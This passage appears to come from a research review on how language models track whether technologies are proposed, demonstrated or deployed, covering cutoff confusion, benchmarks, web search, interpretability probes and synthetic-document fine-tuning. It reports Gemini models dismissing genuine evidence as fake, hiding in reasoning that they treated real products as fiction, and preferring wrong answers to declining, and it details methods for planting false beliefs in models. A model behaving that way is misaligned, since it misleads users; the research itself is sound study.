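Models have also disputed the existence of products that people were already using, and sometimes the current year. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum post from April 2025, a user reports that Google's model described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed the discrepancy to the computer's clock. After the user objected, the model's reply included an apology but then placed 3 April 2025 about a year ahead.

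Its successor, Gemini 3, did much the same in November 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried to persuade an early version that the year was 2025. He gave it articles and pictures, but it dismissed them as fakes and listed the supposed signs that AI had generated them. The model accepted the date after he realised he had forgotten to turn on web search and did so.

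The writer Alice Blair had Gemini 3 edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. In its written reasoning, Gemini treated the newsletter as fiction and GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as an imaginary model. Nothing in its edits showed this.

A model can doubt that a product exists even when search results name it. Kaufman (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, asked Gemini 3 Pro which language models were the most advanced. The search results included GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real, but Gemini treated them as speculative in its reasoning. By Kaufman's account, its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem was wasted effort. Still, a slightly different answer could have presented two deployed products as rumours.

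Gemini 3 Pro also tended to give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer. On a factual test by the company Artificial Analysis, it answered 53% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to only 26% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore question whether one real product exists and make up facts about another.

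A few users' stories can't show how common these denials were, but they fit the finding that models tend to date their own knowledge too early. A model that assumes no time has passed since its training data ended will nearly always be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 came out four months after its stated cutoff. If people use such a model evenly over the year after its release, the average conversation takes place ten months after the cutoff, so if the model isn't given the current date, its best guess is a date around then.

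### Sixteen times better in a year

Old training data do the most damage to a model's knowledge of AI itself. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. People compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same project, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to mid-2026, and the latest score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

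| Date | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at the test's launch | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The percentages fit a set of 240 projects, which would mean that the best agent went from 6 acceptable results to 99 in about a year, doubling roughly every three months. Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. In mid-2026 the testers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its work.

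A model trained on text up to the end of 2025 would learn that the best agents fail on more than 97% of freelance projects. That figure accurately reflects its sources, but by November 2026 the success rate was sixteen times as high. Even a model with data up to May 2026 would miss the latest score. A model's information may also be older than its cutoff, since academic papers tend to test AI systems that are already behind the best.

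Telling the model to be cautious wouldn't correct this, because its answer already understates what agents can do. If caution means demanding strong evidence before calling something demonstrated, the model will say more confidently that agents can't do the work. The warnings about AI hype in its training text have the same effect.

Caution could also mean moving every probability towards 50%. That improves this answer and spoils others. Suppose the model gives a 5% chance to each of ten statements that a technology has reached a later stage, and only the one about AI agents has come true:

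Brier score = [(0.05 − 1)² + 9 × (0.05 − 0)²] / 10 ≈ 0.093

Answering 50% to all ten would score 0.25, which is much worse. Answering 50% to the statement about AI agents and 5% to the rest would score 0.027. The model therefore has to know which subjects change quickly and roughly how long ago its training data ended. A good answer from memory would be that agents managed 2.5% in October 2025, that the figure has probably risen a lot since then, and that the user should look up the current one.

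### Benchmark results and use at work

The Remote Labor Index's "automation rate" is the percentage of tested freelance projects that an AI completed successfully, though a careless reader could take it for the share of freelance work that AI now does. Claude Fable 5.2 is a *deployed* product because paying subscribers can use it. For the narrower use of completing a freelance project unaided, its score supports *demonstrated*, on 41.3% of the projects tested. The score doesn't measure how many clients hand such projects to an agent.

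The average also covers very different kinds of work, so "AI can do freelance work" is too general a claim. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety reported that agents still could not transcribe music, but finished some coding and digital art tasks in minutes when a person would need hours.

Scores also depend on who judges the work. The testers tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge, which they tuned until it matched people's verdicts on older agents. It then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, when people gave it 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, when people gave it 8.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. A judge could catch that only by opening the 3D model in the right software. The AI judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so its scores could help track progress, but a news story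 that quoted them would overstate what the newer agents could do.

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau. A firm could presumably be counted among them just because a chatbot drafts its emails, so that share measures something different from the 41.3% and can't be compared with it.

An Anthropic Economic Index report found that Claude use remained very uneven between countries and that income per head explained much of the difference. Within the US, states with more computer and mathematical professionals used Claude more, although the gaps were closing fast enough that use per person could even out in two to five years. People in all these places had access to the same model, so its abilities can't explain these differences.

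Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Many more drugs could then be proposed without many more reaching patients.

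They don't think the delay is fixed, and they want research into faster ways to test drugs. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

The argument is more convincing for drugs than for freelance work. Someone who wants an advertisement animated doesn't need a regulator's permission to try an agent, so people could start using agents for this work within months of the agents becoming able to do it. Kapoor and colleagues are announcing a new research organisation, and don't measure the delay in either field.

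They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that leading agents had written. The Remote Labor Index is partly a counterexample, because its projects have no answer key and scores still rose very fast. But each project comes with a client's brief, which makes it much less open-ended than research.

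### What web search repairs and what it brings in

When a status has simply changed, a search can fix the answer completely, as it did for Karpathy. But the model has to recognise that it should search. Pęzik and colleagues note that many questions depend on the date without mentioning one. They asked Llama 3.1 to answer from memory whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed intervention, and it relied on outdated limits and showed no doubt. The answer to "Can robots fold laundry?" also depends on when the question is asked.

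The web also has pages about things that don't exist. In the 2023 tests by Tom's Hardware, Google's experimental AI search presented the iPhone 18 as a real product because two websites had pages for it, one of which listed a processor and a camera specification. In December 2024, Google's AI summary described a sequel to the film *Encanto* as scheduled for release the previous August. Willison found that the source was a website where fans invent sequels.

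In both cases the AI summarised its sources fairly accurately, but the sources were wrong. Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes, objects to calling such errors hallucinations. He recommends follow-up requests, such as asking for the evidence for and against a claim, or asking how the latest information changes the answer. In 2026 a German court held Google liable for errors that its AI summaries introduce. It is less clear whether the ruling would cover a false claim copied accurately from a web page.

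Promotional pages are harder to handle because they can be accurate and still mislead. Anyone who looks up Claude Fable 5.2's score may find Anthropic's product page, where the company lists the 41.3% score and the price, and describes the model as able to coordinate more than a thousand other agents. The price and availability are evidence of deployment, while the score comes from a benchmark and the claim about coordinating agents comes from the company's own testing. A summary that put all three in the present tense would make them sound equally established.

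The same page lists earlier announcements, including one that Claude Fable 5 was unavailable and another that access had been restored. A search tool that returned only the first would replace the model's old information with a status that is also out of date.

Searching for what was true at an earlier date is even less reliable. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January to September 2024 and got a page dated that January that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. Websites often update a page without changing its date. Search engines also use newer data to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Someone who asks what stage a technology had reached in 2018 could get an answer influenced by its later success.

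A search can also miss a page that would change the answer. Willison makes this point about OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches dozens of sources and writes a long report. A reader can check the references it gives, but can't easily tell what it missed. If such a tool found Waymo's larger permit area but missed the later freeway ban, it would report the wrong status even though all its citations were genuine.

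## What has been found inside models about the possible, the real and the fictional

A model that gives the wrong stage for a technology may never have learned the right one, or may have learned it and failed to use it, much as GPT-6 Astra recognised unstudied research questions but rarely flagged them as unstudied in ordinary answers. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened, but researchers can investigate by examining the numbers a model computes while it reads. So far they have looked for related distinctions, such as possible versus impossible and real versus fictional, but not for maturity status.

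### Finding a direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every word or piece of a word has a list of numbers, called its *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. A model with 4 billion parameters may use lists of 2,560 numbers. A single number rarely has a recognisable meaning, but a distinction can appear as a consistent difference across the whole list.

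To look for one, researchers write pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice" and "Someone chilled a drink using fire". They subtract the second sentence's activations from the first's and average the result over many pairs:

v = average of (a₁ − a₂)

The result, v, is a *direction*. A new sentence's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in v.

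Suppose a model had only two activations per word. One pair gives (5, 2) for the probable sentence and (1, 3) for the impossible one, a difference of (4, −1). Another pair gives a difference of (2, 1), so the average difference is v = (3, 0). If a new pair has activations (4, 7) and (2, 9), the scores are 12 and 6, so the method picks the first sentence as the probable one.

The method compares two sentences, so guessing would be right half the time. A direction can also reflect another difference between the sentences, such as how common their words are, so the best tests use sentences that somebody else wrote for another purpose.

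### From probable to inconceivable

*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses 70 event descriptions, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. Impossible events break a law of nature, while inconceivable ones make no sense in any world. The researchers asked 149 people to sort the descriptions into the four categories and another 50 to rate how likely each event was.

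| Category | "Chilling a drink using …" | Sorted as intended | Average likelihood (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People gave impossible and inconceivable events almost the same ratings but could usually tell them apart, so they must have used something other than a simple estimate of likelihood. Judging a technology's maturity status could also take more than a likelihood estimate, since two devices can seem equally likely to work when only one exists.

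Hu and colleagues also measured how improbable each ending was according to language models. On average, all five neural models ranked the categories in the same order as the table. A simpler program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) didn't separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which words often occur together.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then looked for the categories inside models, where *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) had already found early signs of them. Lepori's team used the same event descriptions to compute a direction for each pair of categories in 11 open models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They took the activations at the full stop, after the model had processed the whole sentence, and tested the directions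 on three other collections of sentences.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated every pair of categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. Results in the smaller models were mixed. The advantage was clearest on sentences designed to mislead. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, while replacing "microscope" with "traveler" makes the sentence strange but possible. However, "microscope" fits the topic better. The directions reliably got such pairs right, even though sentence probabilities were systematically wrong on them.

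This is consistent with the earlier result that probabilities separate the categories, because Hu and colleagues compared different endings of the same phrase and accounted for how common each ending was. Without such precautions, a sentence's probability also reflects its vocabulary and style.

The directions emerged in the same order during the training of OLMo-2-7B, from earlier to later layers, and from smaller to larger models. The first separated inconceivable events from all others. The second separated probable from impossible events, the third probable from improbable, and the last improbable from impossible. Young children also struggle with this last distinction. It is more relevant to technology than the first, because new devices often sound improbable but seldom sound like nonsense.

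### Agreement with people

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how people would classify events. They scored each event on three of the directions and trained a simple statistical model to predict from those scores what share of people would choose each answer. The model was not trained on people's answers for the event it was predicting. The table shows some of their examples, using the directions from Gemma-2-9B.

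| "Someone is about to …" | People who said it was possible | Prediction from directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The directions captured both clear cases and disagreement among people, and they predicted people's judgments better than sentence probability did across all the human data. But the statistical model had been trained on people's answers about other events, so the language model wouldn't necessarily give the same percentages if asked.

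Finding a direction doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers added directions to the activations of two models as the models generated text. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone fed the child with a" with words such as "spoon". With the direction for impossible events added, its completions included "new song" and "video game". The unaltered model also assigned lower probabilities to the altered completions, and these probabilities fell in the expected order from the improbable direction to the inconceivable one. However, the researchers compared the results with those from unaltered models, and adding a random direction might also make a model write strange sentences. They call this evidence preliminary.

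### Asking whether something is real

The real-or-fictional measure comes from Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used it to check whether training models on false claims had damaged their general sense of what exists. They gave a model text such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and recorded the probabilities of the next word:

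p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The test used 24 famous fictional names, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, and 24 fictional names invented for the test. Each had a real counterpart of the same kind. For example, orrenite, an invented mineral, was paired with olivine. The final score is the average p for the real names minus the average for the fictional ones, where p is averaged over three wordings and three sets of standing instructions.

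Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.992 with famous fiction and 0.938 with invented names, where 1 is perfect. Taking the difference between the two averages cancels out any general preference for the word "real", but it doesn't show which average changed, so the researchers report both. After training on documents about a single false fact, the model became much more likely to call invented names real, while its answers about real ones hardly changed.

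This measure uses the model's next-word probabilities, not its activations. Nutter and colleagues also tried *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They took probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones and applied them to statements that something exists. In Qwen3-14B, the probes separated real names from invented ones by 30 points out of 100, while the question separated them by 87.

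Such probes call for caution, partly because a statement can be true within a story. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on facts about the world also worked on statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and probes trained on such fictional statements worked on facts about the world. A probe might therefore accept "the starship Enterprise travels faster than light" as true, although nobody has built such a ship. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

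Differences in how well known names are also complicate these results. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares six ways of separating fake names from real ones inside a model. One uses a feature that responds to names the model doesn't recognise, and another uses a property of the name before the model processes it. Both could mistake an obscure real product for an invented one. Fame can't explain why models call Hogwarts fictional, since they know it well, but it could explain much of the result for orrenite.

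In an example from *Contrastive Projection* (2026), the model Phi-2 gave heights for Mount Cook, which is real, and Mount Silverhorn, which isn't, with nearly the same confidence. Internally, Mount Cook brought up related words such as "volcano" and "climbers", while Mount Silverhorn brought up only numbers. A heavily publicised device that nobody has built would probably bring up plenty of related words too.

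Even a perfect measure of whether something is real or fictional would miss most of the distinction between proposed, demonstrated and deployed technology. It could not separate demonstrated from deployed technology, because both are real. Proposed technology, such as a planned space station, fits neither category well. The station is not real in the usual sense, but it is not fictional either, since an actual agency may have published the plans.

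### Counting words for "false"

Sutradhar and Roger also wanted to know whether a model that repeats a false claim represents it internally as false. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic that translates activations from the middle of a model into words. For each layer, researchers estimate how a small change in its activations would affect the final layer's activations. They use that estimate to convert the middle activations into the final layer's format, and the model's output step then turns them into a ranked list of words.

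The *falsity readout* is the average number of words meaning "false", "wrong", "mistaken" or similar among the top ten words. The list of words counted has 15 in English and 35 in Chinese, because Qwen models often produce Chinese words internally. The researchers put a claim in the model's standing instructions and took a reading just after it. In the original Qwen3-8B, the readout averaged 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones.

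That contrast is large, but words on such a list can also appear because they fit the prompt's grammar. Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, used the same lens on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. When one source asserted a claim and another denied it, the total probability of words for "false" was over a thousand times higher than after ordinary factual sentences. But most of the rise remained when both sources agreed. The prompts ended with "Therefore, the claim that … is", and a word like "false" or "true" fits grammatically after that, whatever the evidence.

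Comparing words for "false" with words for "true" largely removed this effect:

B = log₁₀(probability of "false" words) − log₁₀(probability of "true" words)

B was positive for 18 of 20 items with conflicting evidence and negative for 17 of 20 with agreeing evidence. The main comparison in Sutradhar and Roger is less vulnerable to the problem, because their true and false claims appeared in the same place with the same surrounding text.

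The falsity readout could help explain a model's errors about maturity, such as describing a device as on sale when it has only been through a trial. If words for "false" appear internally as the model answers, it probably has information that conflicts with its answer. If they don't, the model may represent the claim as true or have no information about the device. The readout measures disagreement with what the model has learned, which may be out of date, so a true report of a recent launch could also produce a high reading.

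### Plausible is not the same as built

A direction for plausibility would often give the wrong maturity status. The leak sensor is plausible even while it is only *proposed*. Hu and colleagues use "chilling a drink using fire" as an example of an event that breaks the laws of physics, but the gas refrigerators *deployed* in many caravans use the heat of a flame to drive their cooling.

Plausibility and maturity also often go together, since most products on sale sound plausible and many wild ideas never get built. If researchers compared ordinary products with science-fiction devices, a plausibility direction would separate the two very well, and they could easily mistake it for a maturity direction.

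### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have looked inside a model for the difference between proposed, demonstrated and deployed technology. Doing so would take sentences that match in plausibility and wording and differ only in status. A first version could test whether a model registers a status that it has just read:

| Status | Present tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The sensor exists only as a drawing. | In March, the sensor existed only as a drawing. |
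| Demonstrated | The sensor works in a test pipe. | In March, the sensor worked in a test pipe. |
| Deployed | Repair crews rely on the sensor every night. | In March, repair crews relied on the sensor every night. |

Each description would continue with the same sentence, "Its purpose is to find leaks in buried pipes", so that the last words are identical whether the technology is proposed, demonstrated or deployed. Researchers would take the activations at that sentence's full stop. The descriptions would need to use both present and past tense because models also represent tense as directions, which *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) identifies and uses to control what models write. A status direction computed from present-tense sentences should still work on past-tense ones.

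Matching plausibility is harder, since a successful trial makes a device more believable. The set would therefore need proposed devices that would almost certainly work, and deployed products that nobody has shown to work, such as a popular app that has never been tested in a trial. People who don't know each device's stage could rate how likely it is to work, and researchers could then match devices across the three stages by their ratings.

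A second version would test what the model remembers. The sentences would name real technologies without giving their status, and the correct answer would be each technology's status at the training cutoff. The main problem is fame, because deployed products usually get more coverage. OLMo models suit this version because their training text is public, so researchers can count how often each name appears and compare technologies with similar counts. They should also compare technologies within the same field, then test the direction on a field they haven't used, because it might otherwise reflect differences between fields rather than status.

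A single direction in a model's activations may not be enough to separate proposed, demonstrated and deployed technology. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 models on statements that were true, false or neither, such as claims about invented cities. Probes built for two answers confidently classified many of the "neither" statements as true or false. Three probes, each trained to distinguish one class from the other two, gave a separate signal for each class. A single scale from *proposed* to *deployed* could likewise hide the fact that a model recognises plans but treats trials and regular use alike. Models are likely to have this weakness because sentences about trials and routine use differ little in grammar.

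Yoon Pyo Lee took two useful precautions in *When Language Describes the Impossible* (2026), a small study of contradictions and paradoxes. Lee kept all versions of an example together in either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a reworded sentence. Lee also trained classifiers on the words alone, which scored at most 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, while the best probe reached 0.79. A status probe should beat a words-only classifier too, as well as sentence probability and the existing directions for plausibility and truth.

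If a direction passed these tests, researchers could add it to a model's activations and ask the model whether people use a device now and whether it would work if somebody built it. A direction for status should change the first answer much more than the second. It should also change the first answer more than a random direction of the same size does. If both answers changed equally, the researchers would probably have found another direction for plausibility.

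## Experiments in training models to keep a claim's status

Developers who want a model to keep plans apart from products could label its training documents, for example with a line at the top of a press release stating that nobody has built the device yet. In fine-tuning experiments, models often learn the claims without learning the label, although they easily understand such a label when it is in their context. The experiments used false or fictional claims rather than proposed technologies, so the results apply to maturity status by analogy.

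### Planting a claim with invented documents

Most of the evidence comes from *synthetic-document fine-tuning*. Researchers choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and fine-tune another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim. "Believe" here means only that the model answers and acts as if the claim were true.

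The researchers planted 24 false claims of four kinds, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model listed the kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised examples of each. The usual set had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers added an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the fine-tuned model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

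| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Plausible but technically wrong | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

One claim came close to overstating a technology's maturity. The claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous backing from the US drug regulator. The approval was in fact controversial, and the drug was later taken off the market.

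Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of belief in three ways:

- *Use in related reasoning.* A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged which temperature each answer fitted.
- *Resistance to challenge.* The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns.
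- *Internal representation.* They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and checked how the probes classified the planted claim.

Most planted claims passed all three tests, except those that contradicted basic knowledge. In the debates, models often defended the claims with details from the invented documents. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. When the researchers put a claim in the model's instructions instead of training on it, the model used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged.

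A stricter probe, trained to separate planted falsehoods from true facts, identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. New product announcements resemble the claims it missed, since a model has little earlier knowledge to contradict them. Slocum and colleagues also found that this probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios, so a model may represent some planted claims a little like hypotheses. But the probe also relied on how ordinary a text sounded, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

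### When the model ignores the warning

In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model recognised the warnings when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

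The failure makes sense because fine-tuning adjusts the model to predict every word of a document, and the shorter warning is only 16 words in a document of about 500 tokens. Treating the claim as true helps the model predict the later sentences that depend on it, even if the claim is false.

One kind of warning did work. The researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations whose instructions listed the false facts and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that it had learned the claims as part of a role. A simpler explanation is that the model could copy the facts from the instructions and had little need to learn them, but the longer warning also summarised the facts and did not prevent belief. The instruction to pretend was less effective at the top of ordinary documents than in conversations.

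*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) found the same problem with stronger labels, using documents from a 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues, who named the effect "Negation Neglect". One set of about 10,000 documents states as fact that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, but notes before and after each document say the story is entirely imaginary.

After fine-tuning on labelled documents, Qwen3-8B treated the planted claims as false in about 9% of its answers, averaged over four tests, compared with 15% without labels. The labels therefore gave no overall benefit, although results varied widely between tests.

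### Changing the gradient instead of the text

Penman's remedy works on the calculation that turns a document into changes in the model. During training, software computes a *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the prediction error. It then moves each number in the direction that reduces the error. Penman's module, called Goggles, adds a correction to the gradient first. In simplified form:

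Ordinary training: new value = old value − s × g

Training through Goggles: new value = old value − s × (g + r)

Here g is the gradient, s is the step size and r is the correction. Small networks compute r from the activations that the document produces, the gradient, and what the model has already learned in this round of training. The documents have no labels. The changes go into an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers attached to a model whose original numbers stay fixed. The finished model runs without Goggles.

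The module has to learn which corrections to make. Penman prompted the original model with a paragraph from a document, the corresponding real facts and a statement that the content was fictional, then recorded its answers to questions. This prompted model is the "teacher". A "student" copy trained through Goggles on the unlabelled documents and answered the same questions without the prompt. Penman then adjusted the module to reduce this total:

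Loss = difference on questions about the claims + λ × difference on unrelated questions

Each difference is between the student's next-word probabilities and the teacher's. The second term, with λ set to 1, keeps the student from changing its answers about anything else. Training a module took about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects, four of Mayne and colleagues' six sets, and roughly 190 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

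A second version attributed the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the planted claim as false.

| Training | Sheeran's gold medal | Invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled fictional | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
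| Goggles, "fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "Redwood test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Distillation from the teacher | 95% | 100% | – | – |

The paper's headline figure is about 91%. The "fictional" version averages 88% across the four tests and the Redwood version averages 95%, so the headline figure seems to combine the two.

Distillation, in the last row, trains the student directly on the teacher's answers while it learns the documents. It did at least as well as the "fictional" Goggles in both tests where Penman used it, and it is easier to understand. But every new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers, while a trained module can process documents on subjects it wasn't trained on.

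### Persistence, side effects and limits

A model trained on labelled documents can respect the labels for a while, but Mayne and colleagues found that further fine-tuning eventually undoes this. Penman writes that the effect of Goggles persists when training continues to push the model towards the claim. The evidence is a run of 656 training steps in which the model began rejecting the claim early and kept doing so. But Goggles stayed on for all the planted documents, so the study doesn't show what happens if a developer removes the module and the model is then trained on more documents making the same claim, as it probably would be with a much-discussed product.

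Side effects were small in the tests. The trained model scored 0.70 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the same as the original model. It scored 0.46 on a set of difficult science questions, compared with the original's 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. Answers about real facts surrounding the planted subjects drifted by 0.007, slightly more than the 0.003 after ordinary fine-tuning. With the Redwood version they drifted by 0.033, and the drift sometimes affected answers about whether real things were real.

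The changes inside the adapter were much larger. Their size averaged 43 on a standard measure, compared with 3.5 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Capping the measure at 3.35 hardly affected the results, so Penman recommends capping it routinely.

Goggles is one researcher's work on a single model with 8 billion parameters. The same model graded its own fine-tuned copies' answers about made-up novelists and other inventions. The published error ranges come from shuffling the documents for one trained module, so they don't show how much a second module would differ. Some figures also conflict. For example, the "fictional" version's result for Sheeran is given as 94% in one place and 90% in another.

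Goggles needs a separate module for each model and each frame (such as "fictional"), and the effect disappears if later training uses smaller steps than the module was trained with. Someone also has to decide which documents go through Goggles. For technology news, that requires working out each document's status beforehand, which is much of the original problem.

### Putting the status in the claim

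A sentence can state a claim's status in its own wording, as in "the company plans to build a sensor that finds leaks". A model has to predict "plans to build" to predict the sentence, so it should be less likely to lose this marker than a note at the top of the page. Penman's labels were separate from the claims, so the 9% result doesn't show whether putting the status in the wording would work better.

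Slocum and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that wording matters. They started with poor documents that stated a false claim vaguely and inconsistently, then had a model revise them to improve one quality at a time. Clearer and more consistent statements strengthened belief in the claim considerably, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less. A vague hint that a product is still in development may therefore teach a model little. A direct statement such as "Nobody has built this sensor" would probably work better, especially if the document repeats it wherever it describes the sensor's abilities. A summary of the document could still omit the statement.

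### Labelling the source

Models can learn to trust one source more than another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about them. Separate statements identified the person behind each string, and each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. One tag marked statements that agreed with the answers, and the other marked statements that contradicted them.

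The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags but no questions. It learned more from statements with the tag that had been reliable. The effect was small but larger in bigger models. When asked directly who a string stood for, however, the model sometimes did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one.

Slocum and colleagues found no such effect when they varied whether their documents named famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. The results may differ because nothing in their training data rewarded the model for paying attention to the source. If so, training data with "proposed" labels also needs examples that depend on the label, such as questions about a labelled device where the correct answer is that nobody has built it yet.

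*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models handle conflicting information in their prompts. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. If training works similarly, five copies of a press release could outweigh one careful article.

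Several teams have added source information during pretraining, mainly to make models learn faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain text, because models trained only on text with domains do worse when the domains are missing. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), adding full web addresses let a model match ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion, while labels for quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that labels of those kinds do help, but only when they are detailed.

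A three-way status label is probably too coarse to speed up training. It could still help a model remember which devices exist, but these studies didn't measure that.

The mathematics shows what a label changes. As *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains, a model without labels has to infer what kind of document it is reading:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, label) × P(label | text)

Without a label, a model's prediction for the next word is an average over all possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose "will" follows "The sensor" 40% of the time in documents about proposed devices and 5% of the time in documents about deployed ones. A model that assigns the two labels equal probability gives "will" a probability of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If the text is labelled "proposed", the model can give "will" a probability of 40%. But a user who asks about the sensor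 doesn't supply a label, so the model has to infer it. Labelled training text helps that user only if the model has also learned which label belongs to this sensor.

### Labelling the date

Dating the training texts addresses a different error, *outdated status*. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that adding the date to each text improved a model's memory for facts that change over time and made its expectations about future changes better calibrated.

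*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead trained separate models on text from different two-year periods and combined their predictions. For a question about a given date, the system leaves out every model whose training period ends after that date. This reduced errors based on later information by up to 15%. The method would suit questions about what stage a technology had reached in 2018, which web search handles badly.

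Training on documents in date order can also help. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained one 6-billion-parameter model on web pages in order from 2018 to 2025, and another on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024. They asked both about facts that change, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year. The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and was close to guessing on those from 2024. Models trained in order did best on the year just before their data ended, but forgot some older facts.

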